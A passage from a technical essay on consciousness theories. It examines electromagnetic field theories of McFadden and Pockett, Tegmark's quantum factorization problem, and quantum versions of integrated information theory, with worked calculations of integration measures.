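*Extracellular stimulation and ephaptic coupling of neurons* found in a computer simulation that one pyramidal neuron could alter the timing of another whose axon came within a thousandth of a millimetre of it, with no synapse between them.

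The evidence that fields influence neurons is therefore strong, although most of these experiments used external fields. *Modulation of intercolumnar synchronization by endogenous electric fields in cerebral cortex* explains that the brain's own field is still difficult to separate from the synaptic activity that accompanies it.

None of the experiments shows that the field is conscious. A slice of ferret cortex in a dish responds to weak fields, but few people would conclude that it has experiences. *Coordination of spike timing among the neurons of the cerebellum* reports probable field effects between neighbouring cells in the cerebellum, which McFadden regards as non-conscious. He explains this by arguing that the cerebellum's field barely registers in EEG, perhaps because currents in its tight folds cancel, so its information does not reach the brain's global field. If he is right, influencing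 nearby neurons is not enough to make a field conscious.

Pinotsis and Miller found that the neurons that hold an item in working memory vary from one trial to the next, while the electric field stays more stable. McFadden considers this a serious challenge to theories based on neurons. But a field is a sum over very many neurons, and sums usually vary less than their parts, so stability alone does not show that the field, rather than the population of neurons, holds the memory.

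### MRI scanners and other strong fields

If consciousness is an electromagnetic field, strong external fields should disturb it. A hospital MRI scanner commonly has a 3-tesla magnetic field, about 30 trillion times as strong as the field the brain produces just outside the head. Yet people inside a scanner can think and talk normally.

McFadden replies by citing Pockett's observation that everyday external fields hardly affect the EEG, presumably because their frequencies and strengths do not match those of brain waves. He adds that suitable external fields do affect thought, as in transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), which uses magnetic pulses to induce currents in the brain. In his view, evolution and development have tuned the brain to its own field, so outside fields may disrupt thoughts but cannot produce coherent ones.

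The first reply is right about the neurons. A steady magnetic field pushes only on moving charges and induces no currents in a still head, so it has little effect on the channels that make neurons fire. But it greatly changes the total field at every point in the brain. The cemi theory therefore has to count only the part of the field that influences neurons, and McFadden does use that influence to separate conscious from non-conscious information.

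If the part of the field that belongs to the mind is the part that influences neurons, then the neurons determine which part that is. The unity of the field cannot determine it because, as McFadden says, the universe has only one electromagnetic field. Two people in a crowded lift share that field without sharing a mind. Pockett cannot use influence on neurons as a criterion. Pockett could say that only the brain's own contribution to the field matters, and fields add linearly, so that contribution stays intact inside a scanner. But the theory would then need a reason to ignore the rest of the field.

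The evidence from TMS is weaker than McFadden suggests. McFadden describes the fields it induces as similar in strength to the brain's own, but they typically reach around 100 volts per metre in the cortex, enough to make neurons fire directly, so any theory based on neurons also predicts that TMS will affect thought. Strupp raises the same difficulty for every kind of external stimulation, because it always acts on the neurons as well as on the field.

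Strupp proposes blocking the field instead. During brain surgery on an awake patient, a surgeon would briefly insert an electrically shielding membrane between the two hemispheres without cutting any nerve tissue. If the patient's experience and behaviour did not change, this would count against a field that unites the whole brain. Strupp expects no change if only the wiring matters. A change would be harder to interpret, because fields might also help neurons time their firing, in which case the shield could disturb the neurons even if the field itself is not conscious.

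Karl Lashley and colleagues had tried something similar in 1951, placing strips of gold foil and metal pins in the visual cortex of monkeys. They found no loss of visual function and concluded that electric fields were not important for integration in the brain. Hunt and MacIver reply that the relevant fields permeate the whole tissue, so disrupting them near the surface was not enough. This is a fair criticism of Lashley's sweeping conclusion, but the monkeys' normal vision is still mild evidence against theories that require the field to remain undisturbed.

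### Cutting a slab of cortex from its connections

Barrett objects that cutting a conscious slab of cortex from its outgoing connections would change the slab's field. The objection applies to Pockett, McFadden and the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet, who, according to Barrett, claim that the field would still spread through space and join the larger conscious field, so that the person could report the experience.

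Barrett is right that the field cannot stay exactly the same, since the slab no longer drives other regions or receives their signals in response. But the objection does not rule out all influence across the cut. Hunt and MacIver describe an experiment by Chiang and colleagues (2019) in which slow waves of activity in slices of hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, crossed surgical cuts up to 0.4 millimetres wide. Synapses cannot bridge such a gap, so the waves probably crossed through the electric field. Still, a slow wave that sets off a similar wave on the other side is much simpler than the detailed content of an experience.

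In a later account of the cemi theory, McFadden answers the objection indirectly by giving up most of the claim. He estimates that the field of a single firing neuron affects a region only about 0.08 millimetres across, containing at most 200 neurons. To travel further, conscious information needs relays of neurons that fire in synchrony. Cutting the slab's connections would remove those relays, so his theory, like an ordinary neural theory, should predict that the person would no longer be able to report the experience.

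McFadden applies this reasoning to split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the hemispheres. In 2020, he attributed their apparently divided consciousness to the loss of relays, which leaves conscious information confined to each hemisphere. In 2023, he cited newer studies in which the patients' consciousness seemed to remain unified, and said the cemi theory predicts this because the brain still has a single field.

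The two explanations are hard to reconcile. If a single field is enough for unity, cutting the relays should not have divided consciousness. Strupp adds that after such surgery, the slow waves of deep sleep are no longer synchronized between the hemispheres and epileptic seizures no longer spread from one to the other. These are among the strongest electrical rhythms the cortex produces, and even they seem to need nerve fibres to reach the other side.

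## Tegmark's question of how to divide the physical world into parts

Whether a field is integrated depends on whether its parts are overlapping patterns or small cells of space. The same difficulty arises with just two numbers. In the earlier example, where the next values of x and y are each 0.4 times their current sum plus independent noise of variance 1, whole minus sum is 0.124 bits. But we can describe this system equally well by the sum s = x + y and the difference d = x − y, because anyone who knows s and d can work out x and y. The rules then become

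next s = 0.8s + (noise of x + noise of y)

next d = noise of x − noise of y.

Neither s nor d appears in the other's rule, and their noises are uncorrelated because the covariance between the sum and the difference of the two original noises is 1 − 1 = 0. Since the variables are Gaussian, s and d are therefore independent. Knowing its past reduces the variance of s from 5.56 to 2, so s carries ½ log₂(5.56/2) = 0.737 bits about its past. d is pure noise and carries none. The whole system still carries 0.737 bits, because changing variables does not change the total information. The measure is therefore 0.737 − 0.737 − 0 = 0.

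Other choices of variables give other values:

| Parts | Information in the whole (bits) | Information in each part (bits) | Whole minus sum (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y and x − y | 0.737 | 0.737 and 0 | 0 |
| x and y | 0.737 | 0.306 and 0.306 | 0.124 |
| 2x − y and 2y − x | 0.737 | 0.026 and 0.026 | 0.685 |

All three rows describe the same system, so the value depends on both the system and how it is divided into parts. A better measure would not remove the dependence on this division, because all six that Mediano and colleagues compared give zero for variables as independent as s and d. Tajima and Kanai's dimension-counting measure is also zero for independent variables.

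*Greater than the parts* (2021), a review of related measures, argues that a quantity describing the relationship between a whole and its parts should change when the parts do, and treats this dependence as a feature of the approach. That is reasonable for a researcher who has already chosen which parts to study. IIT, however, needs a value that belongs to the system itself, so something other than the researcher's choice has to determine the parts.

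### A quantum state without labelled parts

In *Consciousness as a State of Matter*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2014) asks what could determine how the physical world is divided into parts. He starts with only the density matrix, which describes the quantum state of the world, and the Hamiltonian, which gives the energy and determines how the state changes. Neither specifies which objects the world contains.

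In quantum mechanics, the possible states of a system form a Hilbert space. To divide the system into parts, one writes this space as a product of smaller spaces, one for each part. This is called a factorization. A four-dimensional Hilbert space, for example, can be factored into two qubits in infinitely many ways.

Tegmark's "quantum factorization problem" is the question of why we perceive a world of objects in space when the mathematics allows many other ways to divide it. For example, we can divide the electromagnetic field into regions of space, in which case light carries information from one region to the next. We can also divide it into waves of different wavelengths that each fill all of space. In empty space, each wave oscillates without exchanging anything with the others.

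Tegmark proposes four principles that a conscious system must satisfy, without claiming that they are sufficient:

- Information: it can store a substantial amount of information.
- Integration: it does not consist of nearly independent parts.
- Independence: it is substantially independent of the rest of the world.
- Dynamics: it can process a substantial amount of information.

A raindrop fails the information principle, a sand pile fails integration, a boulder fails dynamics, and a cogwheel can fail independence. Tegmark hopes these principles will also identify the right factorization, since a conscious observer would be an integrated and fairly independent part of the world.

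### Thirty-seven bits for a brain-sized network

Tegmark defines integrated information as the mutual information between two parts,

I = S(part 1) + S(part 2) − S(whole),

where S is entropy, and takes the smallest value over all permitted cuts. Although Tegmark writes it as Φ, this quantity differs from the Φ of IIT 3.0 and 4.0. It measures correlation at a single moment and involves no interventions. Two coins that someone glued together and later separated, both still showing the same unknown side, would score 1 bit.

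Classical bits can in principle be highly integrated. Suppose n bits are restricted to a random selection of the strings they could form. If the selection contains about the square root of the number of possible strings, half of the bits carry information and the other half make each part predictable from the rest. This gives about n/2 bits of integrated information, or 5 × 10¹⁰ bits for the brain's roughly 10¹¹ neurons. But just describing the connections that such a network needs would take a number of bits with more than ten billion digits.

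Tegmark considers a Hopfield network, a standard model of memory in which neurons interact in pairs and the activity settles into one of several stable patterns. Tegmark says that with the usual learning rule, a network of n neurons has at most 0.14n stable patterns. If all of them are equally likely, identifying one takes at most log₂(0.14n) bits, and the integrated information cannot exceed this. For 10¹¹ neurons, Tegmark drops the factor of 0.14 and gets a limit of 37 bits, though keeping the factor gives 34.

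This limit applies to one model of memory and depends on the assumption that the network has settled. The factor of 0.14 describes how many learned patterns a Hopfield network can recall reliably, but such networks have many other stable states, such as mixtures of learned patterns, so the true limit for the model may be higher. We can infer little from this figure about a living brain, whose activity keeps changing.

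### A quarter of a bit for any quantum state

In the quantum calculation, Tegmark permits every factorization and again takes the smallest value. For example, the two qubits in a Bell pair are as strongly entangled as possible and have 2 bits of mutual information. But one can describe the same pair using two new qubits, one for whether the original qubits agree or disagree, and the other for whether the two terms of the quantum state combine with a plus or a minus sign. Each new qubit has a definite value, so the mutual information between them is zero. *A Search for Classical Subsystems in Quantum Worlds* (2024) uses a factorization of this kind to show that entanglement depends on the choice of parts.

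Some mixed states keep a little integration under every factorization. For two qubits, the highest value comes from a state in which three of the four joint outcomes have probability 1/3 and the fourth never occurs. Each qubit then has an entropy of 0.918 bits and the pair has log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits, so the mutual information is

0.918 + 0.918 − 1.585 = 0.25 bits.

Jevtic, Jennings and Rudolph proved that the minimum occurs where the density matrix is diagonal, so one only has to try different arrangements of the four probabilities. Here every arrangement gives the same result. Tegmark found by numerical search, not by proof, that this kind of state is the most integrated and that larger systems are less integrated. Twenty qubits cut into equal halves reach only 0.042 bits.

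Tegmark calls the conflict between these small numbers and the apparent richness of experience the "integration paradox". He considers three explanations for the 37 bits: the brain may use a better code than a Hopfield network; we may be aware of less than we think, as some psychological estimates of only 10 to 50 bits suggest; or the definition of integration may need an additional principle. Tegmark concludes that only the last explanation remains possible given the quantum result, because a quarter of a bit is the limit for any state of any system.

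The definition is at fault because it permits every relabelling of a system's states, a problem that is not really specific to quantum physics. Take two ordinary bits that always agree and are equally likely to be 00 or 11. They have 1 bit of mutual information. If we replace the second bit with one that records whether the two agree, the new bit never varies and the mutual information is zero. Tegmark's quantum calculation permits this relabelling, but his classical calculation does not. Once every relabelling is permitted, the result depends only on the list of probabilities in the diagonal density matrix. A brain and a gas with the same list would have the same score, so this quantity cannot distinguish a conscious system from any other.

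### Independence without change

The Hamiltonian contains more information than the state alone, so Tegmark next looks for the factorization in which the parts interact least. He proves that the interaction is weakest in a description based on states of definite energy. This approach also fails, because a state of definite energy never changes, and in this description contact with the rest of the world drives each part towards such a state. If we divide the universe into maximally independent objects, all change stops, which Tegmark calls the "Quantum Zeno Paradox".

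Tegmark's remedy is to look for autonomy, which combines independence with dynamics. He measures it as the time the environment takes to disturb a system, divided by the time the system takes to make a basic change of its own. In one example, a system of b qubits interacts with a single outside qubit, and its autonomy grows in proportion to 2³ᵇ, so each additional qubit multiplies it by eight. Large objects can therefore be highly autonomous even when they interact strongly with their surroundings.

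Tegmark applies this to a computer. Its memory bits determine their own next states almost perfectly, while collisions disturb the surrounding particles about a million times more often than the computer's clock ticks. Including even one of those particles in the system would sharply reduce its autonomy. IIT could use this as a physical reason to draw a boundary around the bits. But integrated information depends on how the system is divided inside that boundary, and autonomy can't determine that division because relabelling the system's states leaves its autonomy unchanged.

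### Local interactions

Physics does seem to favour dividing the world into points in space. Tegmark notes that the Hamiltonian of the standard model is almost a sum of separate terms for each point, with links only between neighbouring points. Nearly any other division would involve interactions among huge numbers of parts.

In *Locality from the Spectrum*, Cotler, Penington and Ranard (2017) examined whether a system's energy levels alone are enough to identify its parts, if the interactions between parts must be local. They call a Hamiltonian local if only relatively few combinations of parts interact, such as neighbours. A random Hamiltonian usually isn't local under any division into parts, but they argue that when such a division exists, it is almost always unique. Their theorems require at least one example with a unique local description, which they found numerically for short chains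 of qubits. They expect the result to hold for larger finite systems, but have not extended it rigorously to infinite-dimensional ones such as continuous fields.

They also give an exception. A chain of small magnets can be described by each magnet's direction or by whether each pair of neighbours points the same way. Apart from details at the ends, both descriptions give a chain in which only neighbours interact, so locality gives no reason to prefer either one. *Wave packets from the spectrum* (2026) reports that even random Hamiltonians come close to having only pairwise interactions under some factorization, so requiring approximate locality may exclude very little.

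A rule that prefers the fewest interactions also creates a more basic problem for IIT. The sum and difference in the two-variable example do not interact at all, so the rule would choose them and give an integrated information of zero. It would also divide light in empty space into independent waves. Tegmark answers that a system's interactions with the rest of the world make some parts special. Charged matter, for example, responds to the field at its own location. But this answer already relies on separating the system from the rest of the world, which is another choice of factorization.

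### Whether the state can settle the choice

In *Does the Hamiltonian determine the tensor product structure and the 3d space?*, Stoica (2024) argues that energy levels can never determine a unique factorization. Any transformation that leaves the Hamiltonian unchanged turns one factorization into another with the same pattern of interactions. For ten qubits, these transformations have at least 1,024 adjustable parameters, while those that preserve a given factorization have only 31.

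Cotler and colleagues count such candidates as equivalent, so the two results are compatible. But the difference matters for IIT, which requires the current state as well as the rules. Two equivalent factorizations can have identical rules but assign different states to their parts for the same overall quantum state. Evolution in time is one transformation that leaves the Hamiltonian unchanged. Someone who knows only the Hamiltonian therefore cannot tell whether the units are in their present state or the one they were in an hour ago, and φ_s can differ between the two.

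*Quantum Mereology* (2020) also uses the state to look for the factorization in which a system behaves most like a classical object in an environment. (Mereology is the study of parts and wholes.) Tegmark had already noted that the best division depends on the state, since a clock on the left side of a room calls for a different division from a clock on the right. But if we choose the best division afresh at every moment, the changing division can cancel the changes in the world. *Nothing happens in the Universe of the Everett Interpretation* (2012) had raised this problem. Choosing the division once and for all avoids the problem, but then one moment has a special status that no known law gives it.

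Soulas, Franzmann and Di Biagio proposed a unique factorization in 2025, based on the Hamiltonian and the state. Stoica (2026), in *Comment on "On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory"*, replies that they obtain it by fixing infinitely many quantities that describe entanglement. Either these quantities must follow a prearranged course in time, or someone must fix them at one special moment, or entanglement can never change, which contradicts experiments. This seems a strong objection to the claim that the parts follow from the state and the Hamiltonian alone. Nature could still have preferred parts, but a theory may have to include them from the start.

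Other recent work adds criteria. *Mereological Quantum Phase Transitions* (2025) selects, from the divisions that available operations permit, the one that scrambles information least. In simulated spin chains, the selected division changes sharply at certain values of the Hamiltonian's parameters. *Causality from the spectrum* (2026) extends the search from spatial parts to causal order and links the result to the definition of an agent. IIT would need both the parts and the causal order, because its calculation assumes that units and their causal order are already defined.

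### Interventions on separate units

Stoica points out that, in practice, physicists infer the parts from experiments. If they know which measurements belong to which part, only one factorization is possible. This suits IIT 4.0, which requires units that an investigator can observe and manipulate. An electrode can change one neuron's voltage while barely affecting its neighbour, which seems a good reason to count them as two units. Later quantum versions of IIT, beginning with *Towards Quantum Integrated Information Theory* (Zanardi, Tomka and Campos Venuti, 2018), also take the parts as given.

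But an experimenter could build a device that raises x and y by the same amount, which changes their sum s and leaves their difference d unchanged. With this device, s and d are the separate units. A defender of IIT can reply that such a device has to act in two places and is therefore two devices. This reply is plausible, but it relies on the locality of physical interactions to decide what counts as a single intervention. The ability to intervene is then evidence of which parts nature has, but cannot be what makes them parts.

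### Maximising over grains

IIT chooses its units by taking the grain with the highest φ_s, where φ_s is measured across the weakest cut between those units. Tegmark does nearly the opposite, treating the choice of units as part of the cut and minimising over both. The quarter-bit limit therefore does not apply to IIT.

Barrett and colleagues describe IIT's rule for an arbitrary patch of matter, whose components may differ in size and shape but are all pieces of space. The sum of two distant voltages is not a piece of space, so the rule excludes it. IIT thus avoids the two-variable problem by assuming that parts are spatial, an assumption that is not in the axioms.

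If the rule covered every choice of variables, the maximum might not exist. In the two-variable example, the parts s + Kd and s − Kd are twice x and twice y when K is 1. As K increases, each part carries less information about its own past, and whole minus sum approaches the full 0.737 bits without reaching it. With Tegmark's measure, a maximum exists for two qubits, but it is no more useful than the minimum. Any pure state of two qubits looks like a Bell pair under some factorization, so every such state would score 2 bits, including one we would ordinarily describe as two unrelated particles.

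## Zanardi, Tomka and Campos Venuti's quantum version

In *Quantum Integrated Information Theory*, Zanardi, Tomka and Campos Venuti (2018) calculate integrated information for quantum systems whose parts have already been chosen, which is a separate problem from choosing the parts. They rebuild the calculation of IIT 3.0 step by step, replacing probability distributions with density matrices and the table of transition probabilities with quantum dynamics. They say they are not trying to account for quantum features of consciousness, and do not claim that their extension is the only one possible. Their Φ applies to any finite network of interacting quantum systems, whether or not anyone thinks the network has experiences.

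### States, noise and one-step maps

A density matrix describes the state of a qubit as a table with two rows and two columns. The two numbers on the diagonal are the probabilities that a measurement will find 0 or 1. The other two record how the 0 and 1 parts of a superposition are related. An experimenter can also ask a different question, whether the qubit is in the equal superposition called "+" or in its opposite, "−". Three states show the difference:

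| State | First row | Second row | Chance of finding 1 | Chance of finding + |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Equal superposition (+) | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Maximally mixed | 1/2, 0 | 0, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The first two are pure states, which means that the outcome of at least one measurement is certain. In the maximally mixed state, both outcomes of every measurement are equally likely, so Zanardi and colleagues use it as noise. It replaces IIT's uniform prior and has the advantage that its matrix stays the same whichever pair of opposite states we call 0 and 1. For a system with d basis states, each number on the diagonal is 1/d.

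The dynamics are a map that turns the density matrix at one step into the density matrix at the next. The map must give a valid result even when the system is entangled with something outside it. Zanardi and colleagues also require that it leave the maximally mixed state unchanged. Every closed quantum system meets this condition, but an AND gate does not, because with two random inputs its output is on only a quarter of the time. The condition therefore excludes the circuit of an AND gate and an OR gate that had 83 values of Φ. Zanardi and colleagues call the condition a technical simplification that a fuller version could drop.

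*Quantum Superpositions of Conscious States in a Minimal Integrated Information Model* (McQueen, Durham and Müller, 2023) points out that IIT 3.0 treats a logic gate both as something that has a state and as a rule for changing states. Classical IIT can ignore the difference, but a quantum version can't, because only something that has a state can be in a superposition. The units therefore have to be the systems that carry the states, and the gates belong to the map that changes those states.

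### Two qubits that swap

In the quantum version of the earlier pair of copying units, qubits A and B swap states at every step. McQueen and colleagues suggest building this system from two photons in a loop of optical cable. Suppose both qubits are in state 1.

To find the effect repertoire of a mechanism, one keeps the mechanism in its current state, replaces everything else with noise, applies the map once and ignores whatever lies outside the purview. If A is the mechanism, B starts as noise, and after the swap B is in state 1 and A is noise. So A fixes B's next state but has no influence on its own next state. For a reversible map, one finds causes by running the map backwards. The swap is its own inverse, so B is also the cause of A's present state.

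Zanardi and colleagues measure the difference between two density matrices by their trace distance,

D(ρ, σ) = ½ ‖ρ − σ‖₁,

which is half the sum of the absolute eigenvalues of the difference. For diagonal matrices the eigenvalues are just the diagonal numbers. The distance is 0 for identical states and 1 for states that a single measurement can always tell apart. Between "certainly 1" and noise the diagonal differences are −1/2 and +1/2, so D = 1/2. Someone who receives one of these two states at random can identify it correctly three times out of four, because the best success rate is (1 + D)/2.

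φ is the smallest trace distance between the repertoire and what remains of it after a two-way partition. The partition divides both the mechanism and the purview in two, calculates a repertoire for each half separately and multiplies the results. A single qubit with a single qubit as its purview allows only one partition, which separates them and leaves noise. For A as mechanism and B as purview, φ is therefore 1/2.

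Larger purviews and mechanisms have φ = 0 in this example. Over A and B together, A's repertoire is noise for A and state 1 for B, and a partition that splits off the noisy qubit reproduces this exactly. If the mechanism is the whole pair, the next state is 1 for both qubits, but the two single-qubit repertoires give the same result. A mechanism's core effect is the purview with the highest φ. For A this is B, which is also A's core cause. The mechanism's φ is the smaller of its cause and effect values. The swap therefore has two "concepts", the IIT 3.0 term for a mechanism with its core cause and effect, and each has φ = 1/2.

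The answer would be the same if A were in the superposition +. Every pure state of a qubit is equally far from noise, so superposition doesn't change φ here. Classical IIT's table has no entry for such a state.

### From concepts to Φ

The conceptual structure operator collects all the concepts in one matrix. It has a block for each mechanism in each direction of time, and each block holds the core repertoire multiplied by φ and by 1/2. Qubits outside the core purview count as noise. Two networks have the same conceptual structure if all their blocks agree, and the trace distance between their matrices measures how much their structures differ.

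To cut a network in two, one gives each half its own map, calculated with noise in place of the other half. Φ is then

Φ = min D(C, C_cut),

where C is the operator of the intact network, C_cut is that of the cut network, and the minimum runs over all ways of dividing the network in two.

The swap has only one such cut. After the cut, A and B each receive noise instead of the other's state, so both concepts disappear. The intact matrix has four blocks, one for each qubit and direction, each with a total weight of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The cut matrix is empty. The distance is half the total weight lost, so Φ = ½ × 4 × ¼ = 1/2.

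### Why the classical pair has larger numbers

Under the 2023 formula, the classical pair had a φ_s of 2 ibits. Its big Φ, according to McQueen and colleagues, is 2 in IIT 2.0, 1 in IIT 3.0 and 4 in IIT 4.0. The quantum value of 1/2 is a trace distance, which is on a different scale, so it does not mean that qubits are less integrated than ordinary bits. Ibits are based on a logarithm of probabilities, while the trace distance is a difference of probabilities and can never exceed 1. If the probability of a unit's state rises from 1/2 to 1, the doubling gives 1 ibit and the difference gives a trace distance of 1/2. For ten binary units whose joint next state is certain, the values are 10 ibits and a trace distance of 1,023/1,024.

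This ceiling changes one of Barrett and Mediano's problems, because finer levels no longer make the measure infinite. If a site with d levels copies another perfectly, its φ is 1 − 1/d, which is 0.5 for two levels, 0.9 for ten and 0.999 for a thousand. The value in ibits, by contrast, grows without limit. Finer levels still always raise φ, so there is still no best grain. A field, or any other system with infinitely many basis states, has no maximally mixed state, since 1/d would have to be zero.

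Unlike the earth mover's distance of IIT 3.0, the trace distance also does not require a distance between states. Memory remains a problem because a one-step map is Markovian by construction.

### Rings and one-way chains

In a permutation network, every site passes its state to another site and receives one in return. If the sites form two or more separate cycles, a cut between the cycles destroys nothing and Φ is zero. If they form a single cycle of more than two sites, the least damaging cut splits off one site. Three concepts disappear: that site's own, the concept of the site that sends to it, which loses its effect, and the concept of the site that receives from it, which loses its cause. Each contributes half its φ, so

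Φ = (3/2)(1 − 1/d),

or 3/4 for qubits. A ring of three has the same Φ as a ring of three million, since only the damage near the cut counts.

The quantum cut replaces influence in both directions with noise, whereas cuts in IIT 3.0 and 4.0 have a direction. This affects feed-forward networks. Take three qubits in a row. At each step B takes A's state, C takes B's state, C's old state is lost and A receives fresh noise. Nothing ever returns. A has no cause in the network and C has no effect, so neither forms a concept. But B has a cause in A and an effect in C, so its φ is 1/2, and every possible cut destroys one or the other. The definitions then give Φ = 1/4, a serious departure from the classical theory, which gives zero. (*Measuring the integrated information of a quantum mechanism* later found that the 2018 version does not match the classical theory.)

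### Halfway between doing nothing and swapping

A quantum interaction can also perform a superposition of two operations. Zanardi and colleagues study a "partial swap", which combines doing nothing, with weight cos²t, and swapping the qubits, with weight sin²t. The swap is complete at t = 90°. Both qubits start in the same pure state, so the partial swap leaves their state unchanged. As in the classical pair with both units on, all the integration comes from what would happen if one qubit were noise.

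Their formulas give the following values of Φ:

| t | Core effect of A | Φ |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | A | 0 |
| just below 35.3° | A | 0.15 |
| just above 35.3° | A and B together | 0.38 |
| 45° | A and B together | 0.57 |
| just below 54.7° | A and B together | 0.47 |
| just above 54.7° | B | 0.38 |
| 90° | B | 0.50 |

Near the ends, each qubit mainly influences one qubit, either itself or the other. In the middle, A mostly influences the joint state of both qubits. Although φ changes smoothly, Φ jumps at the boundaries because the core effect switches from one purview to another.

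This middle phase depends on the superposition. A's φ at the halfway point is 0.40 with the superposition, but it would be 0.25 if a coin toss decided at each step whether to swap or do nothing. In the coin-toss case, no joint purview would give a higher φ than a single qubit. Of all the 2018 results, this is the clearest case of quantum dynamics producing integration that a classical mixture of the same operations lacks. The effect doesn't require entanglement in the starting state.

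But t is also a length of time, so if the interaction acts continuously, the table shows the results of choosing shorter or longer time steps for the same two qubits. At 180° the network again does nothing, and Φ returns to zero. For larger networks, Zanardi and colleagues try a fixed time step, one that shrinks as the total interaction gets stronger, and one chosen to give the highest Φ. The physics of the network doesn't determine which to use, though the last resembles IIT's own rule for choosing a grain.

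### The "holistic" phase

Zanardi and colleagues classify networks by how Φ grows with the number of qubits, just as physicists often classify matter by how a quantity changes with system size. They call a network "holistic" if Φ grows exponentially. This is possible because every non-empty subset of qubits can be a concept, and n qubits have 2ⁿ − 1 such subsets.

Their example uses an interaction that acts on all the qubits at once. It shifts the phase of the quantum state one way if an even number of qubits are in state 1, and the other way if the number is odd. All the qubits start in the superposition +. At the strongest setting, every subset that a cut divides has a φ of at least 1/2. Any cut divides at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 subsets, and each of them contributes half its φ, so

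Φ ≥ (2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1)/4.

For ten qubits, this lower bound is already about 128. In simulations of three to five qubits, each added qubit roughly doubled Φ.

For interactions between pairs of qubits, the evidence is only numerical. In networks of up to seven qubits, Φ grew approximately as n^2.4 when neighbours on a ring interacted, and as n² when every qubit interacted with every other. It is hard to distinguish this growth from growth under the global interaction in such small networks. At five qubits, the fitted curves give Φ values of 5.2 for the ring and 7.2 for the global interaction, but at a hundred they would give about 6,500 and 4 × 10³⁰. Zanardi and colleagues present the slow growth under pairwise interactions as a speculation with preliminary support.

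A network can be holistic even if its parts interact weakly. If the global interaction runs for only a thousandth of a radian per step, each subset's φ may be as low as two millionths, but 50 qubits have so many subsets that the same bound puts Φ above 500 million. Φ also depends on the starting state. If all the qubits start in 0 instead of +, the global interaction has no observable effect on any repertoire, and Φ is zero however many qubits there are.

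Known fundamental forces do not act on all particles at once. For interactions between neighbours, Zanardi and colleagues prove that a mechanism's influence spreads at a limited speed, and that φ falls off exponentially beyond the distance this influence can cover in one step. They also find that typical random dynamics make φ exponentially small for small purviews, because information about the starting state spreads across the whole network. After a random map acts on 20 qubits in a pure state, any one of them is typically within about 0.001 of noise. With 40 qubits, it is within about a millionth. Φ itself need not be small, because a purview covering most of the network can still carry the information.

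Larger examples are hard to calculate because the number of comparisons for each cut grows as 3²ⁿ/2, where n is the number of qubits. That is about 2.4 million comparisons for seven qubits and 6 × 10¹⁸ for twenty. Zanardi and colleagues save some time by trying only the n cuts that split off a single qubit, since the best cut is often one of these.

The computation required may be one reason why the measure has had little use in many-body physics, where the phases it defines seemed most promising. Nobody appears to have calculated this Φ for a larger many-body system since. The nearest later work, *Mereological Quantum Phase Transitions*, comes from Zanardi's research on how to choose subsystems and defines its phases without Φ. Zaghi (2025), in *Integrated Information in Relational Quantum Dynamics (RQD)*, proposes a Φ for finding modules in many-body systems, but it is a different quantity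 that depends only on the state. The 2018 definitions have had more influence on theories of consciousness. Kleiner and Tull built on them in their general scheme, and *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function* (2021) uses them in a model where consciousness triggers quantum collapse.

### An entangled pair that does nothing

Nearly all these results start from unentangled qubits. Zanardi and colleagues report a stranger result for entangled ones. A Bell pair has Φ = 3/4 even under dynamics that change nothing, so that neither qubit ever acts on the other.

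The value 3/4 comes from a single concept. Each qubit of a Bell pair is maximally mixed on its own, so neither specifies anything about its past or future. The pair as a whole is in a pure state and remains in it at the next step. Every partition turns the pair's repertoire into noise. The difference between the pure state and noise has eigenvalues of 3/4, −1/4, −1/4 and −1/4, whose absolute values add up to 3/2, and half of that is 3/4.

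This is φ for the pair, however, and the step from φ to Φ is doubtful. The definition of Φ cuts the dynamics and keeps the current state. Doing nothing to a pair is the same as doing nothing to each qubit separately, so the cut network is identical to the original and Φ should be zero. Φ could be positive only if the cut also broke the entanglement in the state. Even then, the distance formula that gives 1/2 for the swap gives 3/8 here.

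The value φ = 3/4 is correct for the Bell pair, and there is a case that a theory of consciousness should count the pair's entanglement as integration. In classical physics, complete descriptions of two separate objects together give a complete description of both. A Bell pair has a complete state too, but descriptions of the individual qubits don't contain it. If a whole exists to the extent that it specifies its own past and future beyond what its parts specify, a Bell pair seems to satisfy that condition directly, and a theory that ignored entanglement would be missing something that exists according to physics.

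But IIT defines existence as the power to take and make a difference, and nothing an experimenter does to one qubit of a Bell pair detectably changes the other. The two could be photons on different continents. φ can be positive without entanglement too. If two ordinary bits always agree and are equally likely to be 00 or 11, the same formula gives the pair φ = 1/2 under dynamics that do nothing. In both cases, φ measures correlation left over from some earlier interaction, much as Tegmark's measure does with two coins that someone once glued together. Classical IIT avoids this by always starting from one definite state of every unit, but a quantum theory can't impose that rule without excluding most pure states.

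The result also depends on the choice of parts. Under the relabelling that removes a Bell pair's mutual information in Tegmark's calculation, the pair still does not evolve, but its φ drops from 3/4 to zero. In the swap, the interaction gives some physical reason to prefer one description, but here the particles do not interact, and only their separate locations favour the original qubits. Zanardi and colleagues mention that minimising over all such "virtual" divisions would give a stricter measure. Under that measure, any pure state of a pair that does not evolve would score zero.

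Integrated information theory is about causes, so a φ above zero without interaction looks more like a fault in the quantum version than a discovery about entanglement. The 2018 repertoires combine what the qubits do to each other with what their shared state already contains, and a repair would have to separate the two.

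## Albantakis, Prentner and Durham's quantum version

Values from the 2018 quantum version are not comparable with those of classical IIT, because the two use different scales and steps. Albantakis, Prentner and Durham (2023) set out to remove this difference in *Computing the Integrated Information of a Quantum Mechanism* (titled *Measuring the integrated information of a quantum mechanism* as a preprint). They require their φ to equal the φ of IIT 4.0 whenever a quantum system behaves like a classical one.

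This requirement follows from IIT's rule for choosing a grain. A brain is a quantum system at its finest grain, and neurons are a coarser description of the same matter. IIT's proponents expect the neuron-level description to have more integrated information, but they can check this only if the same measure applies to both descriptions. The project does not assume that consciousness needs quantum effects. According to the *Reply to Rourk*, the quantum processes in question are the ordinary mechanisms of neurons, described in more detail.

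### The quantum intrinsic difference

IIT 4.0 compares two probability distributions by finding the state with the largest p × log₂(p/q). A density matrix can be treated in much the same way, because it is always a mixture of states that a measurement could tell apart perfectly, each with its own probability. To compare a density matrix ρ with another, σ, Albantakis and colleagues define the quantum intrinsic difference as

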